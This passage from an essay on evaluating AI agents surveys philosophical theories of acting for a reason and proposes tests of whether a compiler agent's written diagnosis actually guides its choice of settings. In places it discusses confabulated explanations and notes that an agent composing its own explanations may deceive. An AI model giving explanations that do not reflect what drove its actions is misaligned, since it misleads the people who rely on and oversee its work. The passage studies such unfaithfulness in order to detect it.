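Chacón Sartori anticipates the objection that two jobs can't establish a general pattern. He agrees, but replies that they can still refute a general assumption. One coherent but false explanation is enough to disprove the belief that coherent explanations are always trustworthy. The reply is sound, but it requires only one well-measured case, which is much less than the experiment was meant to supply. The 61-point difference and the Epistemic Triangle would be irrelevant to it. The reply also doesn't extend to his claims about observability and basing, which are about these models in general and so need more than a counterexample.

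Another objection is that he has only restated the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols in a computer could mean anything if they connect only to other symbols. He replies that the problem concerns systems that fail to connect with the world, whereas his training agent connected with it well enough to diagnose a fault but still could not fix it. That is a real difference, but it makes his second pattern look less like a new kind of machine failure and more like the ordinary case of a mechanic who knows what is wrong with a car and tries the wrong repair. He anticipates this comparison and answers that a human expert knows when a problem is beyond her and can refer it to someone else, while the agent prescribes a fix with equal confidence whether or not the problem is beyond it. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not measure the agent's confidence.

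He argues that if future models don't have the problem, his standard could still be used to describe what they had achieved. This is fair, since a standard can be useful even if the first experiment to apply it measured only one of its three conditions.

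## What it takes to act because of a reason

To test whether an explanation guides an action, we first have to decide what "because of" means. Chacón Sartori asks for a reliable connection from an agent's explanations to its actions, but a connection can be reliable and still be the wrong kind. Philosophers have tried for some sixty years to describe the right kind, mostly using beliefs rather than actions as examples, and they still disagree. Their disagreement matters in practice because each theory leads to a different test, and an agent can pass one and fail another.

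### Having a reason and acting for it

Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams and believe they will get an A for the course. Anna believes it because of her results, and Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Their evidence is equally good, but only Anna's belief is based on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines the basing relation as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it.

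Donald Davidson drew the same distinction for actions in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. In Davidson's account, a reason for action combines an attitude in favour of actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a driver raises his arm because he wants to signal and believes that raising his arm will do so. Many philosophers at the time held that such an explanation fits the action into a familiar pattern and has nothing to do with causes. Davidson replied that an action can fit the pattern even when the person did not act for that reason. The driver may know that he ought to signal, and know how, yet raise his arm to wave at a friend. Somethingmore is needed before we can say that he raised it *because* he wanted to signal, and Davidson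 argued that only causation seemed likely to provide it.

But causation alone isn't enough, as Neta shows in *Basing Is Conjuring*. So-Hyun's friend Adede points to a hairless dog and calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun has good grounds to trust Adede's judgement about dogs, but she doesn't trust it. The remark makes her look, though, and she remembers what the breed looks like and concludes that the dog is one. Adede's remark is a good reason for this belief and helps explain why So-Hyun holds it. But it isn't a reason *for which* she holds it, because she relies entirely on her memory of the breed.

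The same can happen with the agent in the running example. A high miss rate may be a good reason to turn on loop interchange. It may also have helped cause the choice, perhaps because a long table of cache readings led the agent to look at the loops, where it noticed something else. Neither fact shows that the agent turned the setting on for that reason.

A person can act because of a reason that isn't true, as the psychiatrist did when she left her therapy sessions to see patients she did not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly thinks she is unfaithful. It uses the example to distinguish the reason that motivates a person from any reason that would justify the action.

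Most of the theories below were developed for beliefs. Turri's *Believing For a Reason* argues for a presumption that a single account covers both believing and acting for reasons. That presumption is reasonable, but some of the theories' problems are worse for actions.

### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson himself raised the best-known problem for a causal theory of action in a 1973 essay. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and belief are a reason to let go, and they cause him to let go, but he does not do it for that reason or even intentionally. Philosophers call such a route from reason to action a *deviant causal chain*.

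Davidson contrasts the climber with a case he takes from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired because he wanted to kill, but the causal chain went wrong after he fired, so it is doubtful whether he killed his victim intentionally. Similarly, an agent might turn on loop interchange to cut cache misses but get its speed-up from vectorization. Its explanation may still have guided the choice. The climber's case is more troubling for an evaluator because the chain goes wrong between the reason and the action. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a reason to cause an action.

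Beliefs have the same problem. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, becomes rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his evidence that his leg hurts.

A deviant chain could arise in a software agent. Suppose an agent tends to turn on whichever compiler setting it has just mentioned. It writes that loop interchange will cut the cache misses, and turns it on. The agent would also have turned it on after writing that loop interchange would be useless here. Deleting the explanation would change the action, so the explanation is a cause, but the agent is responding to the setting's name and not to the claim about it.

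### Three repairs to the causal theory

On the simplest causal theory, a person bases a belief on a reason if the reason causes the belief in an appropriate way. Philosophers have tried to define "appropriate" by how directly the reason causes the belief, by the habits through which it does so, or by how the person views the reason.

McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, requires the cause to be direct. In his example, a man plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen. The device fails, but a short circuit in the wiring makes a spark, and the room burns. The short circuit is an *actual cause*, because without it there would have been no fire. It isn't a *direct cause*, because it acts only through the spark. Once we fix whether there is a spark, the wiring makes no further difference. The device is a direct cause, because a working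 device could have started a fire without any spark from the wiring, but it isn't an actual cause, because it failed.

In plain words, McCain's three conditions for basing a belief on a set of reasons are these:

- Each reason can make a difference to the belief without working through any of the other factors under consideration.
- Each reason did make a difference on this occasion. If a backup would have produced the same belief, we may switch the backup off before checking, provided that switching it off changes nothing while the reason is in place.
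- The reasons are enough together. If they stayed and all the other direct causes went, the person would still hold the belief.

The man with the scalded leg fails the first condition. Seeing Sylvia affects his belief about his leg only through the pain, so if we hold the pain fixed, it makes no difference whether he saw her. The climber also fails it, because his wish affects his hands only by making him nervous.

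To apply the conditions to the compiler agent, we replace the belief with the agent's choice of setting. Suppose the relevant factors are its written diagnosis, the cache readings, a habit of turning on interchange for grid programs, and the user's request for speed. To test the first condition, an evaluator holds the readings, habit and request fixed and replaces the diagnosis with one that blames slow disk reads. If this changes the agent's choice for at least one setting of the other factors, the diagnosis is a direct cause. To test the second, the evaluator starts with the factors as they were in the actual run. If the habit alone would have produced the same choice, she suppresses it, confirms that the agent still chooses interchange with its diagnosis intact, and then changes the diagnosis.

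The third condition is stranger when applied to an action, because the evaluator keeps the diagnosis and removes everything else, including the request for speed. Without that request, the agent has no reason to change the program, so the diagnosis fails the condition unless we count the request among the agent's reasons. We should count it because, on Davidson's two-part account, acting for a reason takes both a belief and an aim, and the diagnosis supplies only the belief.

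McCain's requirement of directness also has a problem. Ye points out that someone may infer "p and q" from "p and q and r", and then infer p. Intuitively, "p and q and r" is one of her reasons for believing p, even though it leads to p indirectly, through "p and q". Agents often reason this way. If an agent writes a diagnosis, then a plan to turn on interchange, and then the command, the plan may be the only direct cause of the command. McCain would answer that the command still depends on the diagnosis, because the agent bases the command on the plan and the plan on the diagnosis. That answer is reasonable, and it suggests testing each link in a chain of written reasoning separately.

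Turri's repair relies on habits. On his theory, a person believes something for a reason if the reason causes the belief in a way that manifests the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of trusting testimony or of reasoning in a certain pattern. Nobody has a habit of believing that his leg hurts when he sees Sylvia, so the theory gives the right verdict in that case. Ye's counterexample is Joe, who always runs when he believes he is late for class, and always believes he is running when he runs. Joe therefore has a stable habit of coming to believe that he is running whenever he believes he is late, but lateness is not his evidence that he is running. One might object that this habit isn't purely cognitive because it involves Joe's legs. Ye replies that ordinary inference also involves physical events in the brain, so the objection would exclude ordinary inference too.

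Joe's case also counts against Chacón Sartori's definition. The connection between Joe's two beliefs is fully reliable, and so is the connection between statement and action in an agent that always turns on the setting it has just named.

On Ye's own theory, a person bases a belief on a reason if the reason causes the belief, and does so because she believes that the reason supports it. Ye explains the two roles with a computer mouse. Pressing the key triggers the cursor to move, while the engineers who built the computer caused the key to have this effect. Anna's exam results trigger her belief that she will get an A, and they do so because she believes that good results lead to good grades.

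In Ye's view, it isn't enough for the reason and the belief about support to both be causes. Suppose a woman thinks the room is hot and that this makes it likely she is perspiring. These two thoughts excite her so much that she starts to perspire, and she notices. Both thoughts helped cause her belief that she is perspiring, but she holds it because she can feel the sweat.

Ye's theory handles Sylvia and Joe well but has more difficulty with the climber. Suppose he is unnerved by his belief that the danger is a reason to let go. That belief then explains why the danger loosened his grip, as Ye's definition requires, but he still did not let go for that reason. Ye is writing about belief and isn't trying to solve this case. But anyone who applies the theory to actions will need a further condition on how the reason causes the action, and Davidson could not find one.

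### Reasons that wait behind another cause

Keith Lehrer invented a case in 1971 to show that a reason need not cause a belief. A lawyer defends a man accused of eight murders. The evidence indicates that the client committed seven of them, and everyone assumes that he also committed the eighth. The superstitious lawyer consults the cards and concludes that his client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes through the evidence again, finds a complicated argument that proves it, and sees that the argument is correct. But he wants so badly to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found that the argument could never have convinced him. Only his faith in the cards can overcome this wish. Lehrer thought that the argument nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. If so, and if knowledge must be based on a good reason, the lawyer's belief is based on an argument that did not cause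 it.

Marshall Swain tried to accept this verdict while keeping a link with causation. In his counterfactual theory, a person can base a belief on a reason that did not cause it, if the reason would have caused it had the actual cause been absent and the person still had both the reason and the belief. The lawyer would believe in his client's innocence without the cards only if he also lacked his contrary wish, and then the argument would have convinced him.

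Swain distinguishes such a reason, which is a backup that does not cause the belief, from a reason that is one of two actual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second case with a table that has four legs at the corners and one in the centre. Either the corner legs or the centre leg alone would hold it up. This is called overdetermination, and a person whose belief is caused by two reasons, each sufficient by itself, bases the belief on both.

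Joseph Tolliver objected to Swain's theory with an example about a pendulum. A physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. She knows that each can be worked out from the other, but she bases her belief about the period on her belief about the length, not the reverse. Suppose the measurement had not caused her belief about the length, and she had still held both beliefs. Tolliver claims that her belief about the period would then have caused her belief about the length. Swain's theory would therefore count her belief about the period as one of her actual reasons for her belief about the length, even though she measured the length. A defender could reply that this would require the student to make a new inference, and that the theory should exclude such changes, but the theory would then need a rule for which changes are allowed.

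Alvin Goldman rejected the example of the lawyer. In his view, it seems wrong to say that the lawyer knows his client is innocent if he believes it solely because of the cards. Goldman's verdict is better for judging an agent, because a person who wants to steer an agent by correcting its explanation gains nothing from an explanation that would have mattered only in other circumstances.

Swain's thought experiment is still useful as a procedure, because overdetermination can hide a reason the agent acted on. Suppose the user has said that she likes loop interchange, and that either this remark or the agent's diagnosis would be enough to make the agent turn the setting on. An evaluator who changes only the diagnosis will see no effect, but would be wrong to conclude that the diagnosis played no part. Davidson makes a related point about freedom, that a man who acts on his own wants acts intentionally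 even if something else would have made him do the same thing without them.

The evaluator can delete the user's remark and then change the diagnosis. If the agent's choice now follows the diagnosis, the diagnosis may have influenced the choice from the start, or it may have begun to do so only once the remark was gone. The evaluator can't tell which from the choices alone.

### Whether the agent regards it as a reason

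Another answer to the lawyer's case is that he bases his belief on the argument because he recognizes it as a good one. On a *doxastic* theory, a person bases a belief on a reason if she believes it is a good reason for that belief. To handle the pendulum case, Tolliver added the condition that, roughly, accepting the reason for the first time must make the person more confident in the belief. When the student calculates the period from the length, she becomes more confident about the period but not about the length, so her belief about the length is not based on the period.

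Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, defends a related idea, that people often settle what their reasons are by stating them. If someone says that, to the best of his knowledge, his reasons are such and such, we usually tell him to make up his mind rather than to study his psychology further. Leite compares a sincere statement of reasons to a declaration of intention, which normally makes it true that the speaker has the intention. The speaker must also find better reasons or give up the belief if the ones he stated turn out to be bad. Leite allows for exceptions when a person is irrational.

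Leite's idea fits beliefs better than actions. A person usually still holds a belief after defending it, so the reasons she commits herself to can become the reasons for which she holds it. An action is soon over, so a later explanation can't change the reasons for which it was done. The idea is more helpful for explanations given before the action, because it suggests checking whether the agent keeps its commitment. If the agent says it is choosing a setting because of the miss rate, and then learns that the counter was broken, it should reconsider the setting.

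In the standard objection to doxastic theories, a member of a religious cult, Ezekiel, believes whatever the leader, Exidor, tells him. Exidor tells him that his faith in God is good grounds for all his other beliefs, and Ezekiel accepts this too. It would be absurd to say that he now bases his belief that it is raining on his belief in God. People can also base beliefs on reasons without regarding them as reasons, as young children might if they lack the concept of evidence. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz 1997) describes a hypothetical case in which bar patrons receive subliminal messages that the bar sells hot pretzels. Many come to believe it, although they are unaware of the messages, and a patron who responds to them reliably might even know it.

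Confabulation is a greater worry for an evaluator than either of these. The split-brain patients who made up reasons for their movements would probably have endorsed those reasons if asked. A test that relies on endorsement would therefore accept confabulated explanations, which it should reject.

Korcz later combined the two approaches in a causal-doxastic theory. A person can base a belief on a reason if the reason causes the belief by a route that stays inside her cognitive structure, meaning her beliefs, experiences and inferences, as long as she hasn't rejected it. She can also do so by believing that it is a good reason, provided that this further belief arises in the right way from the reason and the belief it is supposed to support. The theory excludes the Sylvia case because a falling teacup isn't part of anyone's cognitive structure, and the Ezekiel case because his view of his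 reasons came from Exidor.

The condition about rejection covers a person who changes her reasons for a belief. Suppose she believes that Pablo Neruda was a great poet because all great poets are revolutionaries and he was a revolutionary. She later sees that the conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, but she learns that he won the Nobel Prize and believes that only great poets win it. She still accepts both of her old premises, but they are no longer her reasons for thinking he was a great poet.

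Critics call the theory ad hoc because it joins two unlike conditions with an "or". Korcz replies that people do take account of reasons in two ways, by being moved by them and by reflecting on them. He acknowledges that it is hard to say which events are inside the cognitive structure. Even if his defence succeeds, the "or" makes the theory too lenient for testing whether an explanation guides an agent's actions, because an agent could satisfy it by sincerely endorsing a reason that had no influence on what it did.

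### A dilemma for both approaches

Miracchi Titus and Carter argue in *What the Tortoise Should Do* that these theories fail for a common reason. Some describe the process in general terms, such as direct causation or stable habits, that can also fit what they call a "widget", a mechanism that produces a belief whenever certain states are present, without the person appreciating how those states bear on the belief. Others also require the person to believe that the reason is a good one, and then have to explain how that belief has its effect.

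In their example of the first problem, a person outside on a cold day wants to get warm and comes to believe that she will find a way to. Since she can normally satisfy such desires, the desire is some evidence that she will. She may believe it because she appreciates this evidence, or simply because she wants it to be true. McCain's conditions can't distinguish these cases, because the same desire directly causes the same belief in both and his account doesn't require the content of her reasons to matter.

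The second problem goes back to an 1895 story by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept that the conclusion follows from the premises. The tortoise agrees, adds this to the list of premises, and still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs another premise to link the longer list to the conclusion, and so on without end. In the same way, if a reason can produce a belief mechanically, as a machine produces a widget, so can a reason together with a belief that it is a good one. Requiring a further belief about how those two fit together raises the same problem again.

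Ye argues that a regress of this sort stops at basic beliefs, such as the belief that a simple rule of logic is correct, which need no further reasons. This may well be right about what justifies beliefs about support, but Miracchi Titus and Carter are asking how such a belief operates, and even a perfectly justified belief could operate like a widget.

Their own solution is to stop trying to define basing in neutral terms and to describe it as the exercise of a competence, in which the person shows proper respect for her reasons in pursuing her aim. They compare this to saying that a thermostat is something that regulates temperature, an answer that a study of electricity would not improve. This may be the best account of what basing is, but it doesn't give an evaluator anything to measure. The dilemma is more useful to her, because it shows that an ordinary causal test can miss whether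 the action depends on the *content* of the reason.

A single change to an explanation can't establish that an agent acted because of a reason, but a pattern of responses can provide evidence. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional account, on which a person bases a belief on a reason if she is disposed to revise or give up the belief when she loses the reason. Neta points to several ways of undermining such a belief. For example, So-Hyun, whose belief about a dog rests on its breed, might learn that the dog is not a Chinese Crested, that her memory for breeds is poor, or that this dog is not typical of its breed. The last would leave her general belief about the breed intact and undermine only its application to this dog.

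Neta considers defining the basis of a belief by what would undermine it, but finds that this reverses the order of explanation. Doubts about So-Hyun's memory threaten her belief because she relies on her memory. This is a good objection to the definition, but what would undermine a belief can still be used to test what the belief is based on, just as doctors identify measles by the rash even though the disease explains the rash. The test should allow for agents that reason badly, since an agent that ignores a good objection to its reason may still have based its choice on that reason and failed to see that it no longer holds.

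### From theory to test

Each approach leads to a test that an evaluator could run on the compiler agent.

| Theory | Test | In the compiler example | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Change the stated reason | Replace the diagnosis of cache misses with one of slow disk reads, and keep everything else fixed | Whether the agent responded to the claim or only to a word in it |
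| Counterfactual | Remove the rival cause | Delete the user's remark that she likes interchange, then change the diagnosis | Whether the diagnosis was at work before the remark was gone |
| Doxastic | Ask whether the agent endorses the reason | Ask whether a high miss rate is a good reason to turn on interchange | Whether the reason had any effect |
| Dispositional | Check the pattern across many cases | Reword, deny and undermine the diagnosis on many programs | Whether the agent regards the diagnosis as a reason |

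An evaluator usually wants to know whether correcting an explanation would change what the agent does. The causal theory is the best starting point for this, if it also requires the action to follow the content of the explanation across many cases. Suppose the agent writes that interchange will cut the cache misses. If the evaluator rewords this without changing its meaning, the agent should make the same choice. If she changes it to say that interchange will *not* cut the misses, the agent should usually choose something else, even though the explanation still mentions interchange. If she adds that the miss counter was broken, or that interchange has no effect on misses on this machine, the agent should reconsider. If the choice never changes, she should look for a rival cause and remove it before concluding that the explanation had no effect. Endorsement is worth recording, but it can't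 replace these checks.

This standard is weaker than what most philosophers mean by acting for a reason. A climber would pass it if he lost his nerve, and then his grip, whenever he had a reason to let go and only then. The standard also describes how an agent generally behaves, so it leaves some doubt about any single action. An agent that normally follows its diagnoses may have acted from habit this time. Passing it also does not establish that the agent appreciates its reason in the way Miracchi Titus and Carter require, which depends partly on whether a machine can do so at all. An evaluator needs to know whether the agent appreciates its reason before she credits it with understanding, but not if she only wants to know whether a corrected explanation will lead to a different action.

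## Whether a machine can act for a reason at all

Theories of basing start from someone who has reasons, so if a machine has none, it is a mistake to ask what the compiler agent's choice was based on. Some philosophers think machines have no reasons. Others think that even machines much simpler than an agent have them, in a sense good enough to explain what they do.

### Why some philosophers doubt it

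Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, separates the reasons *why* something happens from the reasons *for which* someone acts. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, his oversleeping explains his absence, but it isn't a reason for which he stayed away. If he sees his doctor because he keeps oversleeping, then the oversleeping is a reason for which he acts. There are clearly reasons why a robot behaves as it does, since its programming gives it tendencies that its surroundings trigger. Sandis asks whether it can also act in light of considerations that it takes to favour its action.

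Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that black-box models, whose inner workings people can't follow, can't act for reasons. On causal or dispositional theories, reasons are states that produce an action or incline someone towards it. Graff finds it unclear how such states in a black-box model could amount to a normative attitude, such as regarding something as counting in favour of a decision. On interpretative theories, giving someone's reason means showing why her decision seemed good from her own point of view. Whoever gives the reason must be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why she thought it important. This assumes that she has concerns and beliefs we can recognise, and Graff thinks black-box models don't meet that condition. He recommends causal explanations for them instead, and warns that talk of reasons may lead users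 to rely on the models too much.

Sambrotta objects to language models in particular. He argued in 2025 that they remain outside the "logical space of reasons", and *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (Sambrotta, 2026) develops the point with the philosopher Robert Brandom's ideas about what it takes to mean something. On this view, to understand a claim, a speaker has to know what follows from it and what it rules out, and she has to belong to a community whose members hold one another to what they say. When she asserts something, she commits herself to it, and others may challenge her to defend, correct or withdraw it.

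Sambrotta distinguishes following a rule from behaving as the rule requires. A cat that happens to cross the road only when the light is green complies with the traffic rules but doesn't follow them. In his view, language models comply with the norms of good inference in the same way, because they have learned which words tend to go together. Human feedback during training doesn't change this, because it only changes which words a model is likely to produce, whereas adults who correct a child treat her as answerable for what she said. He concludes that a chatbot that gives reasons, responds to challenges and retracts a claim is still only simulating assertion.

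### Why others accept it

Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* relies on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Nobody could predict its next move by tracing the electrons, but a good player can often guess it by assuming that the computer knows the rules and wants to win.

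Zerilli applies this to *classifiers*, programs that sort cases into categories, such as a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Its "beliefs" are the facts it receives about a prisoner and the generalisations it has learned from earlier cases, for instance that people over 21 with very serious offences are high-risk. Even a short list of such beliefs can be useful. Zerilli cites Dressel and Farid's finding that age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the ratings of a real tool that used 137 variables. If the list showed that a tool associated Hispanic heritage with crime, a prisoner could use the list to challenge his rating. Zerilli claims that something in the tool plays the role in our interpretation that beliefs play when we interpret a person, not that the tool literally has beliefs.

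He also argues that we should hold machines and people to the same standard. If a council bans tall buildings and says it wants to protect nearby parks, we accept that explanation without scanning the members' brains. Human brains are at least as hard to follow as neural networks, so he thinks we should normally accept such explanations for machines that do the same job. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* replies that the cases differ because people who give a reason often go on to regulate their conduct by it. The council's statement is informative partly because its members will feel some pressure to protect parks next time.

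Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from *motivating reasons*, the considerations that count in favour of an action in the agent's eyes. These can be false, like Othello's reason for killing Desdemona. They suggest reading "in the agent's eyes" without requiring awareness, so that a piece of information is a system's reason if it plays the right role in determining the output. They similarly use a "deflationary" sense of reasoning, in which a system reasons if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions when it has certain information.

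Their main example shows that this role involves more than making a difference. A hiring system advises a manager, Herbert, to reject an applicant, April, whom he would have shortlisted. April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system may treat the bribe as a sign of bad character, or it may only give the degree less weight. If Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he still doesn't know which of these reasons it had, and he might agree with only one of them. The same problem arises with the compiler agent. If it drops loop interchange when it learns that the miss counter was broken, it may have lost its reason for the change, or it may have taken the broken counter as a reason to leave the machine alone.

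Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend a similar conclusion in *The Reasons of AI Systems*. They start from the observation that people use AI systems because they perform well. Good performance alone can't show that a system acts for reasons, since dishwashers perform well too. They suggest adding responsiveness to facts, which a dishwasher hardly has. A good AI system gives good recommendations across a wide range of situations because it responds to the facts that favour them, so its success isn't luck.

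None of this establishes that a language model has anything like a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide that question into whether such models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong. In one study they discuss, Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Li and colleagues then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the position from the model's internal activity. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and was wrong 1.7% of the time.

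A probe can show that a model contains some information without showing that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether the output changes. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

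Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about dispositions to act. They find how models play games suggestive but not decisive, and think the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough that pursuing a goal is the best explanation for them. One reason for doubt, given in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), is that language models may change their behaviour because of irrelevant features of the prompt. If trivially rewording the user's request makes the compiler agent choose different settings, "it wants to make the program faster" is a poor explanation of any of those choices.

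### What they disagree about

Both sides can accept that information inside a machine causes the machine's behavior. They disagree about what else is needed for that information to be the machine's reason.

Sandis and Graff hold that, to act for a reason, a machine must take the information to favour the action. How demanding this is depends on what "taking" involves. It can't require conscious reflection, because a driver who brakes the moment a child runs into the road has a reason for braking. *“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, acknowledges that philosophers risk over-intellectualising inference. But it also criticises research on faithfulness for looking almost entirely at inputs and outputs. In the philosophical tradition, to infer is to draw a conclusion *because of* how one interprets the evidence,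 and a matching pattern of answers doesn't establish that this happened.

At the lenient end, *Against Coercion* (2026) requires only "weak reasons-responsiveness", an idea from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. An agent has it if, in at least one alternative situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. *Against Coercion* holds that current language models arguably show some of this. However, requiring only one such situation sets a low standard, and a sceptic will still say that the model merely reacts, without recognising a reason.

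Graff's interpretative theories also require an agent to have concerns. The compiler agent has an aim, but the user supplied it. That alone shouldn't disqualify the agent, because a translator also works towards her client's aim. But we can ask why the translator took the job and learn that she needs the money or admires the author, whereas such questions about the agent soon lead to its instructions and training. Zerilli faces a version of this problem, since his risk tool's only goal is to assign risk scores, which is close to saying that it wants to do what it does. He replies that attributing this goal to the tool is justified if it helps people predict what the tool will do. This is a good reply for someone who wants predictions, but it doesn't show that the tool cares about anything, so Graff could accept it without changing his mind.

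The deepest disagreement is over whether playing the right role could ever be enough. Sambrotta argues against this, partly on the grounds that developers train models on statistical patterns, so the models master only statistical norms. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a similar inference, from the fact that training rewarded a model for predicting the next word to the conclusion that predicting words is all it does. This part of Sambrotta's argument is weak because how a system learned doesn't settle what it learned.

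The other part, about answerability, is harder to dismiss. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in where it came from, which nobody could discover by examining the paper. If being answerable likewise depends only on the agent's standing in a community, better performance won't make it answerable. But then tests of behaviour are irrelevant, so Sambrotta can't use the agent's mistakes as evidence for his view either.

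### From classifiers to agents

Graff, Zerilli, and Baum and colleagues mainly discuss systems that other people or programs explain from outside. One method Baum and colleagues describe, LIME, builds a simpler model that behaves like the original in cases similar to the one in question, then explains the simpler model. LIME may show that a classifier labelled a picture "wolf" because there was snow in it. The classifier never receives this explanation, so the explanation can't have guided the decision. An agent that writes a diagnosis before it acts is different, because the diagnosis becomes part of the text the agent has as input when it chooses what to do.

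This weakens one of Graff's objections. The compiler agent is easier to interpret than a risk tool because it has a stated aim and can answer questions about its choice in ordinary language. But Graff requires accurate answers, and an agent can answer fluently and still be wrong. His objection about normative attitudes is as strong as before. An agent may write the right sentence, such as "the miss rate favours interchange", but the dispute is over whether anything in the agent corresponds to it.

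Part of Zerilli's argument doesn't carry over to a system that composes its own explanations. He is willing to assume that classifiers are in good faith because they aren't sophisticated enough to deceive, but that isn't a safe assumption about such a system. He also allows an explanation to be highly idealised as long as it tracks behaviour. That may be enough to forecast what an agent will do, but an onlooker's account could forecast it perfectly even if the agent ignored everything it had written.

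The view of Baum and colleagues carries over best, since a written diagnosis is the sort of information that might help determine the action. They also insist that an explanation by reasons cite the information that actually contributed, not a confabulation. The person building the explanation has to ensure this for a classifier, whereas the evaluator has to check it for an agent.

Explanation by reasons also suits agents because they choose among options. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that such explanations presuppose options, because they explain why a system chose one thing rather than another. An agent with a list of compiler settings has options in a straightforward sense, so an evaluator can ask why it chose interchange and not one of the others.

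### The functional reading of "reason" and "basing"

Chacón Sartori tries to avoid the dispute with what he calls "epistemic functionalism". He applies words such as "grounded" and "coherent" to language models literally, but defines them by what can be measured rather than by inner experience. Like Zerilli, he follows Dennett. He says his findings don't depend on whether machines are conscious.

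This approach is sensible, but he doesn't complete it. He gives definite conditions for coherence and grounding, which he describes as properties of outputs. Basing is a relation between an explanation and an action, and he describes it only as "a reliable connection". A functional definition needs to say what the connection does. On a definition that fits his approach, an agent bases its action on an explanation if the action depends on the explanation's content in the way it would if the agent were treating that content as a reason. An evaluator can check for this by rewording, denying and undermining the explanation, as in the dispositional test.

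Chacón Sartori also says that his experiment illustrates Sambrotta's claim that language models only appear to reason. It can't do so on the functional reading, which uses measurable behaviour to determine whether an agent's actions are based on its explanations. Sambrotta denies that any behaviour could show that a model takes part in giving reasons. An agent whose explanations were always right and always guided its actions would therefore meet Chacón Sartori's standard but not Sambrotta's.

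### If the sceptics are right

If the sceptics are right, an evaluator loses less than one might expect, because they do not deny that a machine's behaviour has causes. Sandis accepts that there are reasons why robots behave as they do, and Graff recommends causal explanations. Suppose a motorway sign lowers the speed limit when a sensor reports ice. An engineer can change the report to "dry" and see whether the limit goes back up, without believing that the sign acts for reasons. An evaluator can likewise change the compiler agent's diagnosis and see whether its choice of setting changes to match. If it does, she can correct the agent's actions by correcting its diagnoses, which may be all she wants.

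The user could no longer say that the agent took the miss rate to justify its choice, or that it is answerable for having done so. On Brandom's view of answerability, as Muhammad explains in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, someone who gives a reason takes on commitments, can lose entitlement to them when they conflict, and is bound by how they repair or withdraw what they said. If none of this applies to the agent, contradictory explanations on two runs are only evidence that its output is unstable, not a broken commitment. When it apologises for a wrong diagnosis and promises to measure more carefully, the user can't hold it to that promise, though she can still test whether agents that write such promises then measure more carefully.

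Somebody may still have to answer for the result. Baum and colleagues want a person in Herbert's position to be accountable for the decision, meaning open to blame or praise for it. They add that knowing the system's reasons also makes him answerable, because he can then cite the reasons he thought justified the decision. Sambrotta rejects the idea that a chatbot speaks on someone else's behalf, since there is usually no identifiable person who bears responsibility for what it says. Someone is more often responsible for a software agent's work, such as the maintainer who accepts its pull request. If she accepts the change because the agent wrote that it cuts cache misses, that becomes her reason for accepting it, and she needs the claim to be true of the program whether or not the agent made the change for that reason.

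## Recording the explanation and testing its coherence

An evaluation starts from the text an agent produces, whether or not machines have reasons. The evaluator needs a reliable record of what the agent wrote and when. She can then test coherence first, because most of that test requires only the text.

### Saving the text before the outcome

The evaluator saves the explanation word for word, along with everything the agent had seen by then, the action it took, and whether the explanation or the action came first. A time stamp doesn't prove what the agent knew. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of medical AI systems, solves this problem by giving each piece of evidence a random four-character code. If a system cites the code of a test result that was not yet available, it must have used later information. The compiler agent's user could label each set of measurements the same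 way. Use of later information is common in medical research. According to the same audit, Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 92 studies that predicted events during a hospital stay and found that 37 used diagnosis codes that became final only after the patient went home.

The evaluator should also list the explanation's claims before she knows how the action turned out. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites two findings about people: knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was (Fischhoff, 1975), and people judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew (Baron and Hershey, 1988). An evaluator who has seen the run time fall to six seconds may read "will cut the cache misses and make the program faster" as a single claim that has come true. Before seeing the result, she would more easily notice that it makes two claims, one about cache misses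 and one about speed.

### Splitting it into claims

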